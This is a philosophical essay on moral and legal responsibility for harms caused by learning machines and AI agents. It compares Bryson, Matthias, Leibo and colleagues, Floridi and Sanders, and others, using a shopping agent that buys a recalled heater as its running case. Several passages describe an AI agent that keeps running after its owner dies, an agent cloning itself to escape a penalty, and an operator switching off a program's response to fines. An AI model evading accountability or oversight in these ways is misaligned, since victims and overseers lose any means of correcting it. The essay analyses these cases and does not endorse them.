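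She then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each, and learns which methods work. Eventually neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it does this. Johnson says their ignorance makes no difference, because it only means that they were "engaging in risky behavior". This seems a better answer than Bryson's appeal to the principles of optimisation, because Johnson doesn't have to claim that anyone could have foreseen the harm in detail. The designer and user are responsible for putting other people's computers at risk. But her example is an easy case, since planting worms was wrong from the start. It is harder to say what the maker of a useful and carefully tested program did wrong.

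The idea that people should answer for machines had also reached British research policy. In September 2010 two research councils brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences, and in 2011 the group published five Principles of Robotics, usually named after one of the councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). In the draft that Winfield posted as *draft ethical principles of robotics*, the second principle begins "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." Under the fifth, every robot should have a person legally responsible for it, much as every car has a registered keeper. The fourth concerns deception, and Bryson reads it as also requiring that owners and operators can get a clear description of a robot's goals and abilities. On that reading, a maker who followed the principle could not easily use ignorance of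 how the robot worked as an excuse.

The Principles show that others shared Bryson's view, but they are weak evidence that it is right, because Bryson helped to write them and they state who is responsible without arguing for it at length. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics commentary on safety, robots as products, and responsibility*, observed that if responsibility lies with humans, we need to understand what happens to it when robots take over work from people. She also thought that the existing law and ethics that the Principles try to fit into might need development.

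Hakli and Mäkelä offer a different kind of support in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). Most arguments against robot responsibility claim that robots lack some capacity, such as suffering or self-reflection, and roboticists reply that they will build it into later robots. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that even a robot with consciousness, emotions and the ability to criticise its own values might not be responsible, because of how it acquired those capacities.

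They rely on a thought experiment by the philosopher Alfred Mele. A university dean wishes that Beth, a philosopher with many interests, would work like her colleague, who happily puts in twelve hours a day, seven days a week. He can't persuade her, so he hires brainwashers who secretly erase her values and install the colleague's. Beth now thinks hard about her new life and approves of it, exactly as the colleague does. The two are now alike in every relevant psychological respect, but Mele says that only the colleague is autonomous, because Beth did not arrange to have these values and can't get rid of them.

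Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is in Beth's position from the moment its makers switch it on, and that learning doesn't change this. A robot needs a goal before it will do anything, including learn. In reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), that goal is a reward function that somebody else wrote. All the robot's later habits therefore develop from a motive it didn't choose and can't get rid of.

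People didn't choose their first motives either. Babies are born wanting food, warmth and attention, and most adults never stop wanting them. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the kind of influence is what matters, and that engineering is more like brainwashing than upbringing. They describe a soldier's son who adopts his father's values, becomes a mercenary, grows sick of killing and ends up a peace activist. They find it hard to imagine a robot changing in this way. But they also accept that something other than an agent can compel a value, which makes it hard to say why evolution doesn't compromise human autonomy too. If a robot could revise everything except one very general drive, its position would look rather like ours.

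Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the robot isn't responsible, and Bryson also needs to show that someone else is. If brainwashed Beth starts neglecting her children, we can blame the dean because he set out to change her. But the makers of a learning system may not have intended the behaviour that caused the harm.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, a programmer turned philosopher, argued that in some of these cases nobody is responsible. According to The Irish Times (2023), the philosopher John Danaher has called Matthias's original paper an obscure article in an obscure journal, but it gave the debate its name. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies*, a chapter on whether such a responsibility gap exists, names Matthias and Robert Sparrow as the main philosophers who think it does.

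*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) starts from a premise very like Bryson's fourth, that people are responsible for a machine to the extent that they control it. An operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator by describing what the machine will do. If she uses the machine as the manual describes, she is responsible for what goes wrong, unless the machine does something the manual doesn't allow for, in which case the maker is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

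Sometimes nobody has enough control over a machine to be responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars with a twenty-minute radio delay. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. In his second version, the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that resembles the difficult stretches. It still drives into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the method was sensible and that he implemented it correctly. The vehicle's decision was based partly on experience it had gathered on Mars.

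Matthias thinks this will happen more and more as the programmer turns from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms". The author of an ordinary program can inspect every line of it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that its designer can't read directly, so she can only test it and watch. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to learn. His example is a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but could not have prevented that particular wait. In genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the software, so the designer doesn't even write the program.

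If responsibility requires control and nobody controls the machine, blaming anyone would be unjust. Society could stop using such machines, but Matthias considers that unrealistic. Otherwise it has to live with this responsibility gap until it finds a new way to assign responsibility.

Bryson and Johnson would reply to Matthias that although the lift company couldn't control that wait on that afternoon, it could control whether to sell a lift that learns by making mistakes. Matthias nearly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this a different point, and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. But it doesn't seem so different if the question is who should answer to the stranded executive. We often hold people responsible for a harm because of an earlier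 decision, as with Dana's careless instructions.

Matthias also argues that statistical knowledge doesn't help to settle who is responsible, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. But a company can know that its product will injure someone without knowing whom. Suppose tests show that a shopping agent misses 1 percent of recall notices, and its developer expects it to come across a recalled product 20,000 times a year. The developer should then expect about 200 dangerous purchases a year. It can't say which tenants will get the recalled heaters, but it knows enough to decide whether to fix the agent, warn its customers or keep it off the market.

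To fill the gap, Matthias later proposed, in *From coder to creator* (2009), five criteria for ascribing purely legal responsibility to such machines, which would avoid disputes about whether they have minds. This is close to the outcome Bryson wants to prevent. By 2023 Matthias's emphasis sounded much more like Bryson's. The Irish Times reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

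### What negligence leaves over

If responsibility doesn't require control over particular outputs, negligence is the obvious basis for holding makers responsible. Porter and colleagues describe a duty of care as a duty not to cause harm by falling below the standard of a reasonable person doing the same job. It does not require anyone to foresee a particular accident. A reasonable developer of a shopping agent would test it on recalled goods, tell customers what it can't do, and look into reports of fires. If Dana's developer did none of this, it was negligent, however surprising the agent's behaviour was.

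This duty becomes more demanding as a technology becomes familiar. The first company whose agent overlooks a notice in a photograph may have a good excuse, but a second company should know about the problem. Negligence therefore covers many of the cases Matthias placed in the responsibility gap, including some behaviour that nobody predicted in detail, but the remaining cases are harder to resolve.

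One difficulty is that many people contribute to an AI system. One company trains a model, another adapts it for shopping, a third supplies the product data, and Dana types the instructions. Each may do their own job as well as anyone could reasonably expect while relying on the others to check for recalls, so the result can be a dangerous product even though no single person was careless. Porter and colleagues suggest preventing this by assigning tasks beforehand. Each task should be clear, suited to the context, achievable for the person assigned it, and compatible with that person's other duties. An engineer who must both ship on time and guarantee safety has conflicting duties. If the companies behind the shopping agent never decided who should check recalls, we can criticise them for that, although it may be hard to say how much blame each deserves.

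Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Porter and colleagues say it is unrealistic to expect a driver to take over an autonomous car instantly, but a company that wants to avoid blame could still put a driver in the seat and call him responsible. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones". Bryson's conclusion that humans should answer for machines doesn't protect them, because a company could follow it by blaming its lowest-paid operator, and would evade responsibility as much as if it had blamed the software.

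There will also be accidents in which everyone took proper care. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. It diagnoses a healthy woman with cancer, and she suffers weeks of fear and expense. The designers knew that this would happen to somebody, chose the less dangerous kind of error and were open about it, so it would be unfair to call them negligent. She could still get compensation under a strict liability rule, as she could for a defective heater, but she would have no one to blame.

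Perhaps it is acceptable that no one is to blame for some harms. We don't find a culprit for every illness or storm, and we didn't find one for the Mars vehicle that the technician steered. A large increase in such cases would be worrying, especially if companies could choose designs that produce more of them. But the existence of blameless accidents is a poor reason to blame machines. The woman with the false diagnosis gains little from learning that the program was responsible, unless holding it responsible changes what it does or brings her compensation.

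### Whether blaming a machine must excuse a person

Bryson's fifth premise is that making a machine responsible disavows the makers' responsibility. But moral blame isn't usually a fixed amount, so blaming one party doesn't have to leave less for the others. When a woman pays a man to burn down her shop for the insurance, his guilt doesn't reduce hers, and a third conspirator wouldn't reduce the guilt of either. In principle, a society could blame a shopping agent and still blame its developer just as much as before.

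Causal responsibility isn't a fixed quantity either. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, that is, a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the result but wouldn't be enough without it. Dana's instruction, the faulty wiring and the agent's purchase all pass this test, so finding one cause doesn't rule out the others. Porter and colleagues also allow several actors to be responsible for the same event in different senses, though they assume that an AI system can't be morally responsible, because it can't choose to act otherwise, or legally responsible, because no legal system treats it as a legal person.

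Money is different, because assigning the machine a share of the liability can leave the victim with less and let the people involved pay less. Suppose the student's losses come to 12,000 euros, and a court divides the liability equally among Dana, the developer, the manufacturer and the agent. The agent owns nothing, so the student is 3,000 euros short unless the others have to cover its share. Insurance could cover that share if someone bought it.

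Blaming a machine can also reduce the blame its makers receive for practical reasons. Journalists and investigators have limited time and may stop once they have a culprit. If a company can say "our agent made a serious error and we have retired it", the public may consider the matter closed. Psychologists can measure whether people blame a company less when they can blame its machine. Bryson's argument depends on the result, because her claim that makers would find it easier to evade responsibility is a prediction about how people behave. The fifth premise makes the stronger claim that assigning responsibility to a machine is itself a way of disavowing responsibility, but this doesn't follow from the idea of responsibility.

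A defender of Bryson could argue that a cautious society should blame only the makers, because blaming the machine as well would bring little benefit and some people would abuse it. That is reasonable, but it depends on the benefit being small.

### The exception Bryson allows

Bryson concedes that the benefit might not always be small. In the long term, she says, treating machines as agents might be a simpler way to control truly complex intelligence, and the advantages of such intelligence might outweigh the drawbacks.

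We already deal with one another this way. A café owner can't look inside her waiter's brain, so she tells him what she expects, praises him when he does well, and dismisses him if he steals. If some future system were too complicated for engineers to predict or correct directly, setting expectations for it and penalising its failures might be the most practical method left, provided the system responded to penalties at all. Bryson's account of volition describes this situation, in which we have no better way than penalties to make a machine behave.

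She thinks that by accepting such an arrangement we would lose our own moral responsibility and with it our moral status. That seems too pessimistic if blaming one party needn't reduce the blame on another. Parents hold a teenager responsible for breaking a window without ceasing to be responsible for the teenager. A society might similarly penalise a machine for its conduct and its makers for releasing it.

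Because of this exception, Bryson's conclusion depends on weighing benefits against drawbacks, and it could change with the technology. If opacity is what makes it worthwhile to treat a machine as an agent, a company could also make its product opaque and then ask for the exception. Bryson's position on volition suggests preventing this by holding the people who made the machine opaque responsible for that choice, whether or not we treat the machine as an agent.

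### Ethics sinks

Chris Schmitz and Bryson, colleagues at the Hertie School, later defined an ethics sink as a responsibility gap "masked by the mistaken attribution of moral agency to an inappropriate entity" (*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, 2025).

For example, a welfare office uses software to screen applications for housing benefit. A woman loses her benefit and asks why. The caseworker says the system rejected her application, the caseworker's manager says staff follow the system, and the supplier says the office chose the settings. Having been told that the system decided, she may believe she has found out who was responsible, whereas in the kind of gap Matthias describes she would at least see that nobody was answering her.

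Blaming machines is a particular risk in government offices because they already transfer responsibility between people. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote that an ideal official carries out an order as if he agreed with it. In return, he bears little or no blame for decisions that follow the rules. This is acceptable in a democracy because responsibility passes up the hierarchy to elected politicians, whom voters can remove. Software in the middle of the hierarchy can prevent responsibility from reaching those politicians if everyone treats the software as responsible.

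Schmitz and Bryson suggest two ways the mistake can arise. First, people may confuse disabling a system with punishing it. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed that we censure a harmful program by modifying, isolating or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this no more holds the program responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible. Second, people may mistake a system for a moral agent because it has a friendly voice and a human-looking face. A company can design both, so what the public believes to be responsible could end up depending on the company's advertising budget.

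Schmitz and Bryson insist that ethics sinks result from design decisions and that AI doesn't make them inevitable. Officials don't need to understand every weight in a model to check its work. If a program highlights the points on which two documents disagree, a clerk can read both documents to check the result. Schmitz and Bryson want offices to keep clear and fair lines of human accountability, make sure that staff can verify the systems they use, and bring in AI only where it doesn't damage an office's ability to carry out the law or provide long-term stability. They say that an institution whose design allows an ethics sink is evidently negligent. On their view, somebody is usually responsible when a sink appears, but there is no way to find that person and hold them accountable.

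Because their definition includes the word "mistaken", anyone who thinks that some machine really could be a responsible agent will deny that blaming it creates a sink, so the concept can't refute them. It describes what goes wrong if Bryson is right about machines, and Schmitz and Bryson have to show separately that she is. Their main argument is that operators can change or delete whatever would make a digital system averse to a penalty.

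Schmitz and Bryson's demand for verification also brings back an option Matthias thought unrealistic, doing without some machines. He chose the lung-cancer program as his example because it was meant for places with no expert to check it. A rural clinic with a pathologist to confirm each diagnosis wouldn't need the program. Under a strict reading of their rule, a clinic without one should turn the program down, even if its patients would otherwise get no diagnosis. A looser reading would let the clinic send every twentieth slide to a city hospital. That would show how often the program is wrong, but it wouldn't help a patient whose slide wasn't sent.

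## Rival philosophical accounts of machine responsibility

Some philosophers agree with Bryson that a society decides whom to hold responsible, but think it should sometimes choose a machine. Others think the decision isn't enough, because the machine must also have certain abilities. To compare these accounts on the same case, suppose Dana's shopping agent is a typical recent product. It runs on a large language model, searches shops, pays with Dana's card and keeps a file of notes about what she likes. It avoids recalled products 99 times out of 100. It has no money of its own, and a bad purchase doesn't change the underlying model unless the company retrains it.

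### Responsibility as reliable behaviour

Gogoshin's case for counting norm-abiding robots as responsible depends on what blame can achieve. Suppose a man promises to help a friend move house, but stays in a sports bar to watch the end of a match. His friend finds out and resents him. Breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, so the resentment didn't make it wrong. But being resented is unpleasant, and that gives the man a reason to keep his next promise whether or not he understands why promises matter.

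A man who keeps a promise to meet a friend only to avoid another quarrel will get the same thanks as someone who came out of loyalty, because the friend can't see his motive. Gogoshin concludes that people use praise and blame to program one another, and that these practices can shape and check behaviour but not motives. Some people do act on moral reasons for their own sake, which Gogoshin calls moral autonomy. But a society that required this of every responsible person would probably have to exclude many adults.

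Dana's agent could pass Gogoshin's test, which requires a robot only to meet the expectations of its role. Buying the heater doesn't disqualify the agent, since responsible people have lapses too, and a shopper who misses one recall notice in a hundred is more careful than many landlords. The agent would also have to follow other shopping norms, such as not inventing a second name to claim a discount twice.

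Gogoshin's test gives an odd result for agents that behave badly. Gogoshin holds that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the capacity that makes someone responsible. A swindler who knowingly breaks the rules every week would therefore not be responsible, while a usually honest trader who cheats once would be. A shopping agent that constantly bought recalled goods would also not be responsible for any of those purchases. Bryson would agree that this agent is not responsible, but she would say the same of an agent that behaved well.

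Gogoshin also concedes that blaming a robot may achieve little. Robots can't feel guilty, so their victims may get no satisfaction from blaming them, and people may use robots as scapegoats. Gogoshin answers that an agent can be responsible even if it never makes sense to blame it. Addiction or poverty, for instance, can leave people unable to give their victims what they want. Gogoshin proposes institutions that would take responsibility on behalf of such people and could do the same for robots.

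For the injured student, that might mean a public fund that pays for her treatment. But then the fund answers for the burn, and a robot that never has to answer for anything is hardly responsible at all. Gogoshin and Bryson therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Gogoshin even leaves open whether a society should want robots as members, which Bryson thinks is the question we should ask.

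### Responsibility in some respects, or by appearance

Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) argues that a machine could be responsible in one sense and not in another. According to Gogoshin's summary, the argument uses a distinction between attributability, answerability and accountability. Attributability concerns character, as when we call a landlord stingy. Answerability concerns judgment, as when we ask her why she chose a particular heater. Accountability concerns regard for others, as when we resent someone for showing too little of it.

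Dana's agent only partly meets the conditions of this scheme. It has a stable preference for cheap goods, which is at least something like a character trait. It can give reasons for a purchase when Dana asks, although they may not be the reasons it acted on. But it is hard to believe that the agent has any regard for the student, and she would want to blame it for lacking that regard. Calling the agent stingy doesn't excuse the company that sells it, so Bryson could accept much of Tigard's view.

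The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh gives more weight to how machines appear to people. In a 2009 paper that Gogoshin discusses, he observes that we judge one another's responsibility by appearances, because we have no direct access to other minds. We also rely on appearances when we treat animals as though they had a will, as we often do. He argues that we should judge robots the same way, and calls the result "virtual" responsibility. He similarly thinks that a robot's moral standing depends on the relations people have with it and can't be determined from its properties alone.

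If an agent's responsibility depends on how it appears to people, then whether Dana's agent is responsible depends on how the company presents it. She will probably think of it as part of the shop if it sends her only a receipt, but she may well blame it if it has a name and a warm voice and tells her how sorry it is about the fire. The program that chose the heater could be the same in both cases. Coeckelbergh may be right about how people react, but Schmitz and Bryson's worry about friendly voices applies directly to his view.

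Gogoshin sees a similar danger in John Danaher's proposal that we give moral status to any robot that behaves like beings that already have it. Someone could build a machine that imitates pain to lure in a rescuer and harm him.

### Personhood as a bundle of obligations

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and two colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, start from nearly the same position as Bryson. They cite her for the claim that a society chooses collectively which things to treat as persons, and that no fact about a machine can force the choice. They think the useful question is which obligations to give to which machines.

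On their view, a person is something with a bundle of obligations, which includes its responsibilities to others and the rights that others must respect. They take the idea from work on property by Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom, who showed that ownership consists of several rights that can be held separately. For example, a villager may have the right to use a field but not to sell it. The parts of personhood can also be held separately, as when children have many rights before they have many responsibilities. For AI, one possibility is "sanctionability without suffrage", where a society could penalise an AI system without giving it a vote.

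Bundles can also consist mostly of rights. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, and the law recognises it as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to look after it. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that spends decades consulting an AI trained on a dead grandmother's diaries and messages. Her great-grandchildren might come to feel they owe it protection, even if they are sure it can't suffer, and they might have no interest in penalising it.

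A society can't enforce an obligation unless it can find whoever has it. Leibo and colleagues call something "addressable" if others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. People have bodies, names and identity papers, and companies have registrations and headquarters. Software is harder to track because it is easy to copy. A penalised agent might clone itself and carry on under a new name, much as the owners of a failed firm may start a "phoenix company" to escape its debts.

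Leibo and colleagues suggest registering agents and describe two ways to do it. One gives each agent a permanent identifier, and perhaps a deposit that it loses if it breaks the rules. The other identifies an agent by its relationships, such as who supervises it, which organisation it works for and which agent created it. If the agent does harm, its supervisor may also be penalised, but less severely than the agent.

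These designs would treat Dana's agent differently. Suppose the company runs ten thousand copies of it for ten thousand customers, and all of them overlook recall notices that appear as photographs. Under the individual design, the copy that bought the heater might lose its registration while the other 9,999 kept making purchases. Because every copy has the same fault, removing one is less sensible here than it would be for a dishonest employee. The relational design does better because it allows closer scrutiny of related agents, but the quickest remedy would be to make the company fix every copy.

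Several ready-made bundles of rights and duties could exist side by side. A "Chartered Autonomous Entity", for example, would have the right to go on existing, own property and make contracts. In return, it would have to keep to its mandate, be transparent, avoid harming the wider system and maintain itself. A temporary version would have no right to go on existing and would have to delete itself under specified conditions.

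### The agent that nobody owns

Leibo and colleagues base their main argument for holding AI systems accountable for harm on a hypothetical case. Someone builds an agent that finds funding and pays its own server costs. The owner dies, the agent keeps running for years, and then it harms someone. The victim can find no responsible person. Other agents may have living owners who hide behind shell companies or decentralised networks. Leibo and colleagues propose treating the agent itself as the defendant, as maritime law does with ships. A court could then seize the agent's money or order its software stopped.

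Such an agent can also serve a lawful purpose. Suppose traders have come to trust a particular AI to settle disputes about late deliveries. They may go on using it after its owner dies because it still works well. Years later, changes in shipping practices may have made its rulings unfair, but nobody has the job of correcting it.

Leibo and colleagues disagree with Bryson about whether there will always be people to hold responsible. She assumes that a machine has makers, owners or operators who can answer for it. Leibo and colleagues consider a rule that every AI must have a human or corporate sponsor, which resembles the British principle that every robot should have someone legally responsible for it. They reject the rule as insufficient because sponsors can die, disappear or hide, and they expect this to be common. Even if the victim finds the sponsor, the sponsor may argue that she neither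 controlled nor foresaw what the agent did.

They don't share Bryson's fear that holding a machine responsible must take the place of holding a human responsible. In their individual design, the authorities would still pursue an agent's operator if they could find one.

Bryson could reply that it is wrong to release an agent that may outlive everyone who answers for it. That correctly blames whoever released the agent, but a victim can't collect compensation from someone who died without leaving any money. A society could ban such agents, but some people would ignore the ban.

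A better reply is that an agent without an owner still depends on other people for a model to run on, a computer and some way to pay. Leibo and colleagues note that the large models come from a small number of identifiable companies, and they assume that someone already holds those companies to account. A company that keeps serving an agent with no known owner could be responsible for doing so. This works less well if the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, although somebody still owns the computer it runs on.

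Registration works only if the same companies refuse to serve unregistered agents. Otherwise, an agent that lost its registration could carry on as before. But if the companies can refuse unregistered agents, they can also refuse agents without a human sponsor. The proposal is therefore most useful for agents whose sponsors disappear after registration. A deposit would help those agents' victims, and Bryson needn't object to it. If Dana left a deposit with a letting agency to cover damage by her dog, nobody would conclude that the dog was responsible.

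Leibo and colleagues would probably call the dog comparison irrelevant. On their view, being a person consists in having such obligations, so once an agent must pay for harm out of its own funds, there is no further question about whether it is really responsible. Bryson has a practical reason to keep asking, because although a deposit compensates the victim, people who believe the agent was responsible may stop looking for the person who released it.

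It also matters who decides what is useful, because making agents liable might be very useful to companies that would otherwise have to pay. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that power will influence the outcome, and say their approach makes such struggles easier to analyse but doesn't resolve them.

Their account gives no strong reason to make Dana's agent responsible today, because Dana and the company are both easy to find and the agent has no assets to seize. If the company collapsed and Dana died, but the agent still had access to an account with money in it and went on buying heaters for her flat, the case for giving it obligations of its own would be much stronger, even though the software was the same.

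### Accountability without responsibility

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders try to evaluate machines morally without calling them responsible. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they count something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules it follows in response to experience. It is a moral agent if its actions can also cause moral good or harm. Such an agent can be accountable, meaning that we may identify it as the source of a harm and censure it, but responsibility would require more, such as intentions. They compare it to a search-and-rescue dog, which can be the source of a morally good action without being responsible for it.

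Whether something meets these criteria depends on which of its features we observe, which Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction. Dana sees only purchases and notes, and to her the agent seems to learn, because it buys quieter fans after she complains about a noisy one. An engineer who can see the whole program may say that the agent follows one fixed procedure, which includes reading the notes. The agent is a moral agent and accountable for the heater at Dana's level of abstraction, but it may be neither at the engineer's.

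This sort of accountability would help an investigator, who could establish that the agent chose the dangerous heater before working out whether any person was at fault. But it doesn't give the agent any duty to answer to the student, and in Bryson's view, censuring the agent doesn't punish it. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) describes such accounts as highly revisionary because they replace the usual criteria for moral agency with more inclusive ones. Bryson's account is also revisionary, but it changes who decides what counts as a moral agent.

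In *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, Tollon (2019) also defends a functional account, but applies it to responsibility itself. He objects to requiring particular inner states because we can't observe them in other people either. He concludes that in some future cases a machine may be morally responsible when no human is, whether or not anyone can punish it. This would fill a responsibility gap in theory, but a victim would gain little beyond knowing what was responsible for her injury, because there would still be nobody who could compensate her or be punished.

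### Three conditions for being held responsible

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit ask whether an organised group, such as a company, can be responsible in its own right. Their conditions, which Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies to language models, are these:

- Normative significance: the agent faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong.
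- Judgmental capacity: it has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge the options.
- Relevant control: it has the control it needs to choose between them.

List and Pettit's conditions for responsibility are much like Bryson's three conditions for a moral action. But List and Pettit think that an agent that meets their conditions is fit to be held responsible, whereas Bryson leaves that decision to society, so they could agree with her on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether to hold it responsible.

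Dai doubts that language models have relevant control, because a model that writes "action A is better than action B" has done neither. This was a fair objection to research that tested models by asking them about imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to drop a cinder block on a teenager's head to prevent an explosion. It is much weaker against Dana's agent, because when the agent writes an order, the shop takes Dana's money and sends a heater.

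Dai also argues that a model that only writes text could be responsible only for individual pieces of text, not for harm that emerges from many of them. Shopping agents raise a similar problem. If thousands of them always choose the cheapest supplier, they may drive careful manufacturers out of business. No single purchase does that, and no single agent could have prevented it, but someone who manages all the agents could have.

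List and Pettit's conditions give a reasonable case for holding Dana's agent responsible for the purchase. It had a choice that mattered, the recall notice was on the page, and it could have bought another heater. It is unclear, though, whether the agent has the understanding to judge its options. According to Gogoshin, List has since suggested that a company can make moral judgments through its compliance department or ethics committee. Perhaps a second program that checks each order for danger could do the same for a shopping agent, but only if that program understood danger.

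Dai contrasts List and Pettit with the philosopher Charles Taylor, who sets a higher standard. Taylor thinks that human agents choose partly according to what kind of person they want to be, as when someone refuses to do something cowardly because she wants to be brave. He also thinks that agents need purposes of their own, whereas a computer is calculating the payroll only because somebody uses it for that. By this standard Dana's agent isn't responsible, since its goal of finding cheap heaters comes only from her. Dai prefers to treat AI as the outcome of political processes and to ask who took part in them, which returns the focus to people, as Bryson would want.

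### Moral agency without consciousness

Semler defines a moral agent as something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. This takes four capacities: intentional action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler argues that none of these requires phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the agent, though many philosophers think at least one does.

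Intentional action requires beliefs, desires and intentions, but these needn't feel like anything. A teacher who wants a marker to write on the whiteboard may have no particular feeling of wanting it. The concept of pain seems harder to have without consciousness, because part of it is knowing what pain feels like. Semler replies that we also have a concept of other people's pain. An agent without feelings could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. That knowledge would be enough for the agent to work out its obligations.

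Semler illustrates responsiveness to moral reasons with Aleks, who can take a quick path home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would hurt nobody. To be responsive, he has to notice that the bystander would get hurt, treat this as a reason against the quick path, and be able to choose differently because of it. Moral understanding goes further, in that someone who understands why an action is wrong can explain it in her own words and apply the explanation to a similar case. She can do this without having experienced the wrong herself. For example, someone whose friends have always been loyal can still understand what is wrong with betraying a friend.

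An obvious objection is that all these people are conscious, even if they haven't had the particular experience. Perhaps nobody can understand why harm matters without having felt some pleasure or pain. Semler admits that the argument is speculative here, because nothing that now exists has moral understanding without consciousness. But she thinks her opponents must explain why some minimal experience would make the difference. It isn't obvious how having stubbed my toe helps me understand what is wrong with driving someone from her country.

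This admission suggests that current agents are not moral agents unless they are conscious. Semler excludes simple chatbots, but doesn't assess anything quite like Dana's agent. The agent pursues goals and uses words like "unsafe" correctly, so the main doubt is again whether it understands. An engineer could test this by giving the agent cases less and less like a recalled heater. For example, she could ask it to buy a second-hand cot with no recall notice but with a review from a parent who found a loose slat. An agent that avoids every recalled heater and buys the cot has probably learned to look for recall notices without understanding why they matter.

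Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, would not accept success in such tests as proof. He argues that present robots can't recognise moral properties, and so are not moral agents. At most they respond to physical properties that tend to go with moral ones, and he doubts that anyone can find physical properties that do so reliably, even if robots keep discovering new ones. He also argues that robots couldn't properly hold roles such as police officer or teacher, because these come with moral rights and duties. He limits his argument to existing and near-future robots because, he says, we have no evidence yet about later ones.

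Bryson can accept that robots don't recognise moral properties in Miller's sense, because her own recognition condition requires much less; even a dog can meet it. Miller's argument more directly challenges anyone who thinks a machine's abilities could make it responsible. If Dana's agent turned down the cot and did equally well in hundreds of other unfamiliar cases, Semler would have some reason to credit it with understanding. Miller could say that it had only found better correlations, but he would then need to explain how a human safety inspector does anything more.

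## Whether artificial agents can be deterred by penalties

Schmitz and Bryson argue that holding someone responsible works only if penalties reliably dissuade that person, and that nobody can count on a penalty to dissuade software. They think deterrence matters more than understanding. An agent could understand exactly why a recalled heater is dangerous and still be just as likely to buy another one after a court fined it.

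Schmitz and Bryson start from how government offices get their staff to follow rules. A caseworker who dislikes a benefit rule has to apply it anyway, and does so partly because she could otherwise lose a promotion or her job. Courts rely on the same mechanism. Anyone who takes part in such a system has to respond to its punishments, and Schmitz and Bryson write that the law requires "a guaranteed responsiveness to penalty". Responsiveness to penalty here means a lasting disposition to avoid actions because others penalise them.

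Adults have this disposition by nature. They mind spending part of a short life in prison, and they mind losing rank because their families need the salary and most of them enjoy having a little power. Schmitz and Bryson call such aversions permanent, intrinsic and systemic. The caseworker can't decide to stop minding prison, and her manager can't switch the aversion off for her. She can also read the rules and argue about them. Only adult humans who share enough culture to discuss such things have both this ability and lasting aversions. Dogs have the aversions but can't discuss a statute, and language models lack the aversions even though they can arguably understand the statute.

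Whatever makes a program avoid a penalty is part of the program, so people can change it. A developer can retrain it, an operator can give it new instructions or delete its memory of the last penalty, and a hacker may be able to do any of these. Even the threat of deletion may not deter a program, because, as Schmitz and Bryson point out, it need not have any concept of deletion, or anything in it that a threat would change. This is why they compare Floridi and Sanders's censure of programs to swatting a fly. Censure stops the program, as a security team stops a virus, but doesn't give it a reason to behave.

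People's response to penalties is not literally guaranteed. The threat of prison did not deter most of the people now in prison, and a drunk driver may not think about penalties at all. But Schmitz and Bryson's argument requires only a narrower difference between people and programs. The people who run a program control what it avoids and may themselves profit from the offence, whereas nobody else controls whether the caseworker minds prison.

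### When a penalty deters

For an agent that weighs only expected gains and losses, a penalty deters if

p × c > g

where p is the probability that the agent suffers the penalty, c is what the penalty costs the agent, and g is what it gains from the offence.

If a trader can make 10,000 euros by selling a pallet of recalled heaters and has a one in five chance of getting caught, the penalty must cost him more than 10,000 ÷ 0.2 = 50,000 euros to deter him. A fine of 60,000 euros has an expected cost of 12,000, so he doesn't sell the heaters. If the fine is 40,000, the expected cost is 8,000 and he sells them.

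Now a program does the trading on behalf of an operator. The cost c is no longer simply the amount F that the court demands. It is that amount multiplied by a weight w, which determines how much a fine counts in the program's decisions:

p × w × F > g

With w at 1, the fine of 60,000 still deters the program. If the operator halves w, the expected cost falls to 6,000 and the program sells the heaters. If she sets w to zero, the left side is zero however large the fine and even if the court catches every offence. In an agent built on a language model, one sentence of instructions might be enough to do this. Threatening to delete the program works no better, because an operator who keeps a backup can restore it with a few minutes of computing.

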